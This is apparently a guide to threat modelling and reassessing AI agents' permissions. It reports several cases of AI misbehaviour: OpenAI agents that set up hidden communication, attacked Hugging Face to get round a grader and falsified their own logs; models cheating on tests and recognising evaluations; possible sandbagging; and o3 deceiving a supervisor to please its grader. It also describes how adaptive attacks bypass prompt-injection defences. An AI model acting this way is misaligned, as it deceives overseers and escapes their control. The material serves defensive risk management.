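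The agencies recommend STPA because risks in agent systems often come from how parts interact, which is hard to see by studying each part alone. They also recommend STPA-Sec, a version for security problems, and CAST, a related method for finding the causes of an incident. But STPA takes much longer than a checklist, since ten control actions give 40 cases to consider, each with several possible causes. A small organisation could reasonably do the table and the OWASP list in an afternoon, and use STPA only for the few actions that move a lot of money or could injure someone.

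### What an agent is unable to do

Some assumptions in a threat model hold only because the agent lacks a skill. Suppose the hospital knows of a flaw in its payment system but thinks a skilled engineer would need a full day to find a way to exploit it, so somebody writes in the threat model that the agent could not do this. That assumption can become false without any change at the hospital if the provider releases a better model.

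METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and records how long they take. The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it would succeed in half of its attempts. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

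OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. The horizon grew roughly fivefold in under a year, although the range is wide and METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. Over that period, the assumption about the one-day flaw would have gone from looking fairly safe to looking reckless.

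OpenAI's figures for its own research staff show a similar change. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour assignments without human help in March 2026 and 35% in October. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the software that runs the models, so an average can hide how well agents perform the one skill that a safeguard depends on.

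An agent's 50% horizon is also the wrong threshold for a threat model. A company deciding whether to use an agent may care whether it succeeds half the time, but a hospital would worry about an agent that could break into its payment system one time in 20. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks. If its success rate follows the kind of curve METR uses, it would complete 5% of tasks that take a person about 300 hours. METR has too few very long tasks to confirm this figure, but it illustrates how an agent might occasionally complete tasks far longer than its 50% horizon.

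Repeated attempts can raise the risk further. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the agent would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In practice, the attempts aren't independent. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the payment system is one of the tasks the agent always fails, trying again won't help.

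METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how METR treats cheating. In some tasks, the model obtained information about hidden tests or extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. The lower figure is the better guide to how much honest work the model can do. But a threat model is partly about whether an agent will find a way round a rule, and the cheating is evidence that the model can. The higher figure still doesn't show that the model could carry out a 270-hour attack, because cheating on a test may be much easier than doing the task.

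Other features of the tests make agents look more capable than they would be in a hospital. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier work. The people whose times serve as the human baseline also know less about each task than someone who does such work every day, so a "10-hour" task might take an experienced employee much less time.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An operator who reviewed the threat model whenever the horizon doubled would be treating very different advances as equal.

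*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

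Suppose a safeguard is acceptable until agents reach a 40-hour horizon, the current estimate is 10 hours, and the horizon doubles every five months. The safeguard should then last ten months. But if the 10-hour estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the safeguard might last anywhere from about four to sixteen months, so the hospital should plan for four.

Waiting for METR to publish a longer time horizon may not work either, because METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The model's provider can usually notice first that an assumption about capability has failed, since it tests the model before release, but it doesn't know what the hospital has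 assumed. The hospital's own security staff can ask each new model to break into a sandboxed copy of the payment system.

Attackers get better models too, so the assumption that an attack would take a large, skilled team can become false even if the hospital never updates its agent. The Firefox test of Mythos Preview showed how much difference a single new model can make. It is better to fix the flaw, but if the hospital can't, it can keep the agent off any network with direct access to the payment system.

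### Attackers who adapt

Many safeguards against prompt injection work by recognising attacks. The operator tests the safeguard on a set of known attacks, it blocks nearly all of them, and somebody writes in the threat model that it stops injected instructions. A real attacker who is blocked will try attacks outside that set.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence and kept improving them, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences for agents and bypassed all of them, using attacks tailored to each one, with success rates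 above 50%.

An ordinary criminal might do worse than these researchers, who could try many times and often knew how the defence worked. But criminals can study a widely sold product for months, and only one of them has to succeed. Anthropic's retired test of its browser agent showed the same weakness in commercial safeguards.

In all these cases, people wrongly assumed that future attacks would resemble the ones in the test. The people who build a defence are best placed to notice this mistake, by trying to beat the defence themselves or paying someone else to. A customer can ask the vendor whether anyone has done so. The hospital could write that its filter stops common injected instructions, but it shouldn't claim that the filter stops all of them. It could add that the payment limits must hold even when the filter fails.

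### The Binance theft

Attackers can also instruct an agent directly by taking over an authorized user's computer. In October 2026, thieves stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, partly by using one of its internal AI tools. The FBI linked the theft to North Korea.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's initial report. In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the engineer's computer and changed the affected credentials. But the attackers had already learned about his role and colleagues.

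In September the attackers targeted another employee with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices. They found that one of these devices had permission to deploy software to Binance's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy their own program, which launched the attack on the exchange's wallets.

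Binance's defences had, in effect, relied on requests to the AI tool from an employee's computer coming from that employee. This is the confused deputy again, except that the person with too little access was an outsider posing as an insider. The safeguard in the second row of the hospital's table has the same weakness. It depends on identifying who made each request, but a login identifies only the account. For the riskiest requests, the hospital could ask the employee to confirm on a separate device, which an attacker who controls one laptop can't easily do.

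Binance's security team treated the June infection as a problem with one computer and a set of credentials, and handled both properly. But it couldn't undo what the attackers had learned about the staff, so the threat model needed a new entry for attackers who knew whom to target. This is easier to see in hindsight, and Binance wasn't ignoring the danger, since it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Whoever ran the AI tool had a later and clearer chance to notice the attack, because one employee's account was using the tool to gain control of two colleagues' devices. After that, the company still had nine days to find the intruders.

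Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. It also rebuilt its wallet system, its internal AI tools and its access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Rebuilding the AI tools makes sense, but the theft also needed a stolen computer, a deployment permission and a way to authorise transactions. A threat model for the AI tool alone would have covered only the tool's own permissions and missed the most expensive part of the attack. A threat model based on an attack chain like those ATLAS describes would have been more likely to include the wallets.

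### A stolen connection to 700 organisations

An agent's connections can be dangerous even if nobody manipulates the agent. Salesloft, a software company, sells Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Drift passes details of potential customers to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To do this, it holds a token for each company's account.

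In August 2025, attackers stole those tokens and used them to export data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google's security researchers found that the attackers then searched the data for passwords and cloud-computing keys, which could get them into more systems. The theft exposed more than 700 organisations. The attackers didn't need a prompt injection, because the tokens worked for anyone who had them.

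The customers had assumed that only Drift would use Drift's access. A threat model focused on what the chat agent might say to a visitor, or what a visitor might trick it into doing, would have missed the possibility that someone else might use that access. Many operators probably make the same mistake, because the AI model is the new and unpredictable part of the system and gets most of their attention.

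Salesloft had the first chance to notice the attack, since its investigation found that the attackers had been in its code repositories between March and June, well before they used the tokens. Customers could also have noticed, because large exports from unfamiliar internet addresses should look odd. The identity-software company Okta had configured its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved addresses, so the attackers' attempt to use the token there failed. This safeguard didn't require Okta to know about the theft or predict how it would happen.

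The damage an attacker could do with an agent's access token can grow even if the token's permissions stay the same. A company might connect a chat agent to its Salesforce account when the account holds only names and phone numbers. A year later, the company starts keeping support tickets there, and some of them contain customers' passwords. Anyone who steals the token can now read those passwords. The team that moved the tickets could have noticed this risk only if someone had told it that an outside agent could read the account.

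Risk also grows with the number of connections. If an organisation's agents connect to 20 outside services, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing its credentials, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will lose them within a year. The hospital's delivery tracker is one of these services, and it should have a token that can only read deliveries.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In the hospital's table, the agent causes harm by making a bad decision while trying to do its job. The table lists other agents as a danger only because they may pass on errors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did more than pass on errors when they organised the break-in at Hugging Face.

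OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports METR's findings. On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

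The agents shared an internal service for installing software, and nobody had designed it to keep its users apart. One agent used it to leave messages for others. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in and sent over a thousand messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

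The agents seem to have wanted information about how the test scored them. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed the scoring system would check whether they had got them honestly. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked another company to get around a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built. To predict this attack, an operator would have had to guess the agents' mistaken beliefs as well as their goals.

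Several assumptions failed at once. OpenAI had assumed that its agents couldn't communicate. Anyone who judged the test by what a single agent could do had also assumed that the agents would fail separately. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn things that would help the rest, and together they did things that none could have done alone. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained falsified parts, all on a small scale. A threat model that relies on logs to reveal misbehaviour depends on the agents being unable to alter them.

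Large numbers of agents make this sort of failure much more likely. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised way to communicate. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one will do so is 86%, and the others then only have to find it. A pilot with 300 agents would probably not have revealed the problem.

The staff who ran the shared software service had more than two days before the attack began to notice that it was suddenly carrying thousands of messages unrelated to installing software. The people who designed the test could have found the impossible tasks even earlier. Hugging Face had no such opportunity because it didn't know the test was happening.

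The details call for some caution. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read themselves, so they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The records they received left out a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published account, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. These limits cast little doubt on the central finding that the agents weren't isolated.

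The hospital's agents are unlikely to conspire to rob it, because there are three of them instead of tens of thousands and the hospital hasn't trained them to hack. But the hospital assumed in its threat model that the agents communicate only through the channels it set up for them, and they probably also share a calendar, a folder of documents and the notes field in the supplier database. Any of these could carry an instruction from one agent to another, whether an attacker planted it or an agent wrote it by mistake. The hospital should add them to its list of routes and check who else can write to them.

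## When a threat model is reassessed and what follows

The hospital can't recheck every assumption in its threat model every day, so it needs rules for when to look again and for what the agent can do in the meantime. A workable procedure has six steps, which the operator repeats for as long as it uses the agent:

1. An event or a date obliges the operator to review the threat model.
2. The operator withdraws any permissions that may no longer be safe, or postpones the change that raised the question.
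3. Somebody goes through the recorded assumptions and marks the ones that may have failed.
4. The operator retests those assumptions.
5. A named person decides which permissions the agent gets back and whether it needs new safeguards.
6. The operator records the decision, the reasons and the date of the next review.

The operator restricts the agent's permissions before starting the review because a review takes time. Suppose the online shop finds that its refund agent has paid two refunds on one order, which the payment system should have prevented. If the daily cap of $1,000 still works, leaving the agent's permissions in place during a four-day investigation risks up to $4,000. If the agent issues 100 refunds a week and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, returning to human approval for those four days would take about two hours of staff time.

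A planned change doesn't require a demotion, because the operator can finish the review before making the change. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires AI companies that sign it to complete a full reassessment before they put a deliberately changed version of one of their riskiest models on the market. The code also favours giving risk monitoring to an executive who isn't responsible for research or products. The shop can copy this by having the head of finance make the decision, instead of the team that wants its agent back.

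### Events and dates

Most reassessment triggers are events:

| Event | Example at the shop | Assumption that may have failed |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | The agent decides as it did in the trial |
| New tool | The agent can award loyalty points | Money can leave only through the payment system |
| New data source | Customers can attach photos | The filter scans everything the agent reads |
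| New permission | The limit rises to $200 | Fraudsters have little to gain |
| Incident or near miss | The agent attempts a $500 refund | The agent rarely tests the payment limit |
| Newly published attack | Researchers hide instructions in a PDF receipt | The filter stops common attacks |
| Unusual behaviour in the logs | Refunds triple on a Sunday night | Requests come from ordinary customers |

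With calendar reviews alone, many of these changes would be found late. If the shop reviews the threat model every January and July, and the supplier replaces the model in early February, the new model runs for about five months before the next review. On average, a change at a random time waits half the review interval.

Shorter intervals have their own problems. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It thought the extra days had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The longer interval doubles how long a change can go unnoticed if no event brings the review forward, which matters far more than a three-day delay. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage proposed updating the EU code itself every quarter,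 because a slower schedule would leave it far behind the technology and a faster one would make it hard for companies to plan.

Event triggers alone miss slow drift. For example, if fraudsters gradually learn which false claims the agent accepts, its rate of wrong refunds might grow by 10% a month. An alarm that goes off when the rate rises by half from one month to the next would never sound, yet after a year the rate would have tripled (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). If the alarm instead compared each month with the original trial, it would go off in the fifth month.

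Agents' permissions also change over time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly auditing changes to agents' identities and privileges, and periodically comparing the register of approved agents with the agents actually running. The comparison can reveal an agent that someone set up for temporary use and forgot.

Utah now reviews its AI pilots both on a schedule and in response to events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires healthcare companies to send data and meet officials every month, and gives them an open channel for reporting harm at any time. The office also expects a public report each quarter with the date of every move to a new phase and the results that justified it. Doctronic's original agreement had no such figures, so the reports would make it much easier for outsiders to judge the state's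 decisions.

### A register of assumptions

A trigger is useful only if the operator can tell which assumptions it affects. A register links each assumption to its evidence, to a person who has to keep it current, and to the changes that would undermine it:

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Recheck after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system rejects refunds above $50 | A test refund of $51 failed on 3 March | Payments engineer | Any change to the payment system |
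| Serious failures are rarer than 1 in 900 | A trial of 3,000 requests with the current model | Head of customer service | A new model, prompt or type of request |
| The agent can't contact anyone except the customer | The list of its tools and tokens | IT manager | A new tool or token |
| Few customers try to trick the agent | A check of 200 complaints in February | Fraud analyst | A rise in repeat claims |
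| Staff can stop the agent within five minutes | A drill on 10 March | Duty manager | New staff or a new control panel |

When the shop connects the loyalty scheme, it can go straight to the register's row on tools and tokens. The register also shows where the evidence is weak. The fraud analyst's sample is small and will go out of date even if nothing at the shop changes, so that row needs a fixed review date as well. If an assumption's owner leaves, the shop should treat it as untested until somebody takes it over.

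The EU code contains a similar provision. Before releasing a model, a company has to explain in a report why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has to update the report. Writing the conditions down in advance makes it harder to explain a problem away later.

### Rerunning old attacks

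Each time a red team, an incident or a published paper reveals an attack, the operator can save it with the intended result and rerun it after every change. The collection should keep attacks that the agent now resists, because a later change may make them work again. It should also include ordinary requests that the agent once got wrong, because otherwise the operator may make the agent safer by making it refuse nearly everyone.

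One run of each attack isn't enough, because a single run has a 90% chance of missing an attack that succeeds 10% of the time. Thirty runs have a 96% chance of finding it. Running 200 attacks 30 times each takes 6,000 runs, which an operator can automate.

Rerunning old attacks can show that a weakness has returned, but not that the agent would resist new ones, as Anthropic found with its browser agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter existing test results. The shop should therefore reword some attacks each time and pay someone to invent new ones after a major change.

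### False alarms and automatic demotion

Reviews can't catch a failure that unfolds in minutes, so the agencies recommend software that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They suggest comparing an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern and with what it reported doing. They also want several independent monitors to check one another, since a compromised agent may report falsely on itself.

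More monitors also mean more false alarms. If the shop watches ten signals, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, at least one will go off on about 35 days a year. If every alarm demotes the agent for a day, the agent spends nearly a tenth of the year demoted, and staff will be tempted to switch the monitors off. Requiring two alarms on the same day would cut the time demoted to fewer than two days a year if the signals were independent. They often aren't; a big sale, for example, could set off several at once.

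The response can depend on what triggered the alarm. A refund to a card that didn't pay for the order breaks a fixed rule, so one case is enough to demote the agent immediately. A busy Sunday night has many innocent explanations, so the software could halve the daily cap and ask a person to review the activity. Software should be able to lower the agent's permissions, but only a person should restore them.

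An attacker could also set off alarms deliberately, sending hundreds of suspicious claims to get the agent demoted and disrupt the shop in its busiest week. The demotion would still be right, but the shop needs enough staff to cope with it. If the agent issues 5,000 refunds a week, demoting it would leave people with about 167 hours of approvals a week, or four full-time jobs. An operator that has dismissed the employees who could do this work will find it very hard to demote the agent.

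### Rehearsing a rollback

Rollback, unlike demotion, restores an earlier version of the agent. The agencies recommend keeping versions so that an operator can return to one with known behaviour. For the refund agent, this means saving the prompt, tool settings and harness, and knowing whether the supplier still offers the old model.

Once a quarter, the shop could rehearse a rollback to check that these parts still work together. It would switch a test copy to the previous version, process 20 made-up orders and time the exercise. It might discover that an access token has expired, or that the old version can't read notes written by the new one. Rollback doesn't recover refunds that have already gone out, so the shop still needs the two-day hold on payments.

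### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the shop's agent already issues refunds of up to $50 alone, and the supplier announces that it will switch off the underlying model in 60 days. The agent can keep its permissions for now because the old model is still running. The shop first uses its register to work out which evidence will survive:

| Evidence from the old model | Does it still apply? | What the shop does |
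|---|---|---|
| The payment system blocks large and repeated refunds | Yes, because software outside the model enforces the limits | Repeats the tests, which takes minutes |
| Staff can stop the agent and cancel refunds | Mostly | Runs one drill with the new version |
| Reviewers catch 90% of planted mistakes | Partly, since the new model may explain its mistakes more convincingly | Plants 50 mistakes with explanations by the new model |
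| 3,000 requests without a serious failure | No | Runs a new trial |
| Consistent decisions on 100 old requests | No | Repeats the same requests five times each |
| Two weeks of red-teaming | Only for limits outside the model | Reruns the old attacks, then tries new ones |

In the first two weeks, the shop gives the new model 1,000 old requests that staff know the right answers to. The old model gets eight wrong and the new one gets six wrong. That difference could easily be chance, so the shop looks at the individual cases. The new model corrected five of the old mistakes but made three new ones, each time refunding the full price on an order with a discount code.

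One of the saved attacks also works. It is a customer complaint that claims to come from the shop's manager and orders a refund. The old model refused in all 30 runs, but the new one agrees in four. The payment limit keeps each loss to $50, but the shop still adds a filter that sends a person any message claiming to come from staff.

In the third week, the new model makes recommendations on live requests while the old one handles them. The new model then starts at the stage where a person approves every refund. It doesn't have to go back to read-only work because the payment limits still hold and a week of live recommendations has revealed no new problem. It can't start by acting alone because nobody has seen it handle real refunds from start to finish.

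The sample gate requires 3,000 new requests, which takes four weeks. If there are no serious failures and 14 minor ones, and the other conditions hold, the head of finance can let the new model issue refunds of up to $50 alone. Refunds on orders with a discount code still need approval. The shop records the reasons, updates the register and sets the next review. Seven of the roughly eight and a half weeks have gone, so there is little time to repeat anything. Once the supplier switches off the old model, the shop can no longer roll back to it and must fall back on staff issuing refunds themselves.

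At two minutes per request, the new trial takes 100 hours of staff time. A shop that can't spare this could run both models side by side on 3,000 requests and review only the cases where they disagree. Those cases would include any serious mistake by the new model that the old model avoided. The new model's other serious mistakes would be on requests where the old model also made one, and the first trial put the rate of those at no more than about 1 in 900.

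If reviewers find no serious new mistake among the disagreements, and again catch 90% of mistakes, the limit on new mistakes is also about 1 in 900. The two limits add up to about 1 in 450, with at least 90% confidence instead of 95%. If the models disagree on 2% of requests and each disagreement takes ten minutes to examine, the review takes ten hours. Accepting twice the limit for a tenth of the work is reasonable for $50 refunds, though the new model would still need a few days under approval to show that it submits refunds correctly. The shop should write this option into the gate before a replacement comes up, or it will be tempted to pick whichever test the new model passes.

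If the supplier had replaced the model without notice, the shop should have put the agent back under human approval the same day. After a minor update, the shop can rerun the 100 old requests and the saved attacks, and start a full trial only if the results are noticeably worse.

### Review duties for AI companies

The companies that make the models have published their own schedules. The main ones are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses. The EU code sets similar duties for companies that sign it:

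| Framework | Regular review | What brings a review forward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months; an outside check of procedure about once a year | Public release of a significantly more capable model; finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | A decision every six months on whether to update the reports on its most capable models; a review of the framework every 12 months | A material change in capability, a riskier use or a serious incident |
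| Google, April 2026 | A review of the framework at least once a year | Signs that the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it; a new version with significant new capabilities |
| EU code, July 2025 | An updated report on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions; a review of the framework every 12 months | New tools or uses, weaker safeguards, or a serious incident or near miss |

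Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that an internal model poses greater risks. A yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. The policy had five versions between February and July 2026, so anyone relying on a particular commitment should check its date.

Google fully tests a new frontier model before its first public release. It retests a later version only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes this could undermine its earlier case for safety. This saves work on minor updates. But a model can become riskier without becoming more capable, for example if it gets access to more tools or becomes more likely to deceive. The EU code covers both of these changes. Google promises periodic assessments of models that might be able to evade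 human control, but does not say how often it will do them.

The EU code also counts near misses at other companies if the models are similar. An operator could usefully copy this rule, since it could then learn from a database deletion at another company before losing a database of its own.

The August warning about Astra shows why companies need event triggers, since a review every six months could have come too late. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the warning followed a few days of test results, and the company published it the day after reaching its conclusion.

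These reviews won't protect the refund shop, because a model could pass all of them and still refund the wrong amount on discounted orders. OpenAI's governance framework concerns severe harm, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the EU code covers AI models, not the systems that operators build with them.

### What the law adds

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI's governance framework,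 written partly to comply with this law, includes the same two deadlines.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how they could affect patients. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company might get advance approval to use images from new scanners to retrain software that reads X-rays, provided the software's accuracy stays above a set level.

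This approach suits changes that an operator can predict and test. The refund shop could approve minor model updates in advance, on the condition that each one passes tests using the 100 old requests and the saved attacks. It couldn't sensibly do the same for an entirely different model, because it wouldn't know what new mistakes to test for.

Congress may add further duties. In late 2026, members put forward the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. All three were still proposals by early December.

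### Who can afford continuous review

The six agencies recommend constant monitoring, regular red-team attacks and outside reviews of systems with privileged access. A large bank can employ people to do this and spread the cost over hundreds of agents, but a small business has to do much of the same work for one agent. The EU code lets small developers write less detailed reports, but this doesn't help a small business that only uses a model.

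Suppose a dental practice has an agent that reschedules appointments and saves the receptionist three hours a week, or about 150 hours a year. Four reviews of three hours each, 15 minutes a week of reading alerts, and two model changes that take 15 hours each add up to 55 hours a year, so the agent is still worth having. If it saved only one hour a week, the practice would spend slightly more time overseeing the agent than it gained.

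The easiest way to reduce this work is to grant fewer permissions, because each one adds assumptions to check. If the dental agent can only propose a new time, and the patient and receptionist both confirm it, a one-page register and a set of 50 test requests may be enough. The practice can also choose a supplier that gives notice of model changes, keeps old versions available for a few months and reports incidents promptly.

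Suppliers can do some of the testing more cheaply than their customers. A company that sells the same agent to 1,000 dental practices can rerun the saved attacks once for all of them, although it has an interest in reporting good results. A professional association could pay for an independent test and share the findings. Each practice would still have to check its own permissions and rehearse switching the agent off. A practice that can't do both should limit the agent to drafting changes for the receptionist to make.

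## Why good behaviour in an early stage may not carry over

Every gate relies on the inference that an agent that behaved well with few permissions will probably behave well with more. This inference is sound for many ordinary mistakes. A refund agent that misreads discount codes with a $50 limit will also misread them with a $200 limit, so a trial at the lower limit will find the problem. But the inference can fail if the agent behaves differently when watched, if the new permissions allow things the old ones didn't, or if attackers or staff change their own behaviour.

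A longer trial doesn't always help. Suppose the online shop starts out 89% sure that its agent is reliable, meaning that it fails seriously in one task in 10,000. The shop sees a 10% chance that the agent is openly unreliable, failing seriously in one task in 100, and a 1% chance that it is reliable only while someone checks its work. After 300 checked tasks without a serious failure, the chance that the agent is openly unreliable falls to about 0.6%. The chance that it behaves well only while watched rises slightly, to 1.1%, because such an agent is as likely as a reliable one to produce a clean record. Another 3,000 clean tasks under the same checks would leave that chance at about 1.1%.

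### Models that recognise a test

AI models now often notice that they may be in a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But the company also found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

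A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

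*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because somebody is testing it, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Anthropic has also considered the possibility that a model would deliberately do worse on a test to improve its chances of being deployed or to face less monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In a staged rollout, such a model could hide a dangerous skill until it has been approved for the next stage.

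An operator would normally rely on monitoring to catch an agent that behaved worse after promotion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

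One advantage of staged deployment over laboratory testing is that a pilot uses real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports reasoning about grading or oversight in about 62–76% of samples from alignment tests but only 0.12% of ordinary traffic. These figures could miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing about it. A pilot in which a person approves every action may also look more like a test to the model than ordinary use does.

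Test results can still be useful even if a model behaves differently in real use. OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that, to its surprise, models that reasoned a lot about grading respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. A test may therefore show which of two models is safer while giving the wrong failure rate for both.

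This objection weakens the case for staging but doesn't defeat it. An operator can respond by making the stages look alike to the agent. For example, the shop's payment tool can return "refund submitted" whether or not a staff member still has to approve the refund, and the prompt can omit the stage. The agent might still work out the stage from delays or cancelled refunds, so the payment limits have to hold even if it does.

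An agent may behave well in an early stage only because it is being watched. Operators should never let an agent edit its own logs, switch off its monitors or change its own permissions, because these powers would stop anyone from finding out that its good behaviour depended on being watched.

### Pleasing whoever grades the work

Companies train many models by having them attempt tasks, scoring the results with an automated grader, and reinforcing whatever scored well. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

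Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy of each version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

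Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task where keeping the promise meant failing to finish. This is how often they broke it:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

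The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader wanted, even when it acknowledged in its written reasoning that this meant deceiving the supervisor. It showed the same pattern in a second test, which tempted it to falsify reports. OpenAI has separately found that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about grading and oversight during parts of their training.

These percentages don't predict how a product will behave, because companies add safety training before release and the researchers planted the beliefs. When the researchers tested coding style instead of honesty, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose clearly on two of the four main tests, but the evidence was mixed on the other two. The direction of the change should worry operators, because companies are doing more of this kind of training.

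In a supervised stage, the staff who approve an agent's refunds are also grading it. A record of 3,000 approvals may show only that the agent is good at predicting what they will approve. Where the staff are right, predicting their decisions works as well as being right. But if they never open the photos that customers attach, the agent could approve claims whose photos show nothing broken, describe the damage confidently, and still have a perfect record.

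Promoting an agent to the next stage removes the graders. Højmark and colleagues argue that behaviour aimed at a grader's approval may go wrong when there is no grader, or when the grader can no longer affect anything.

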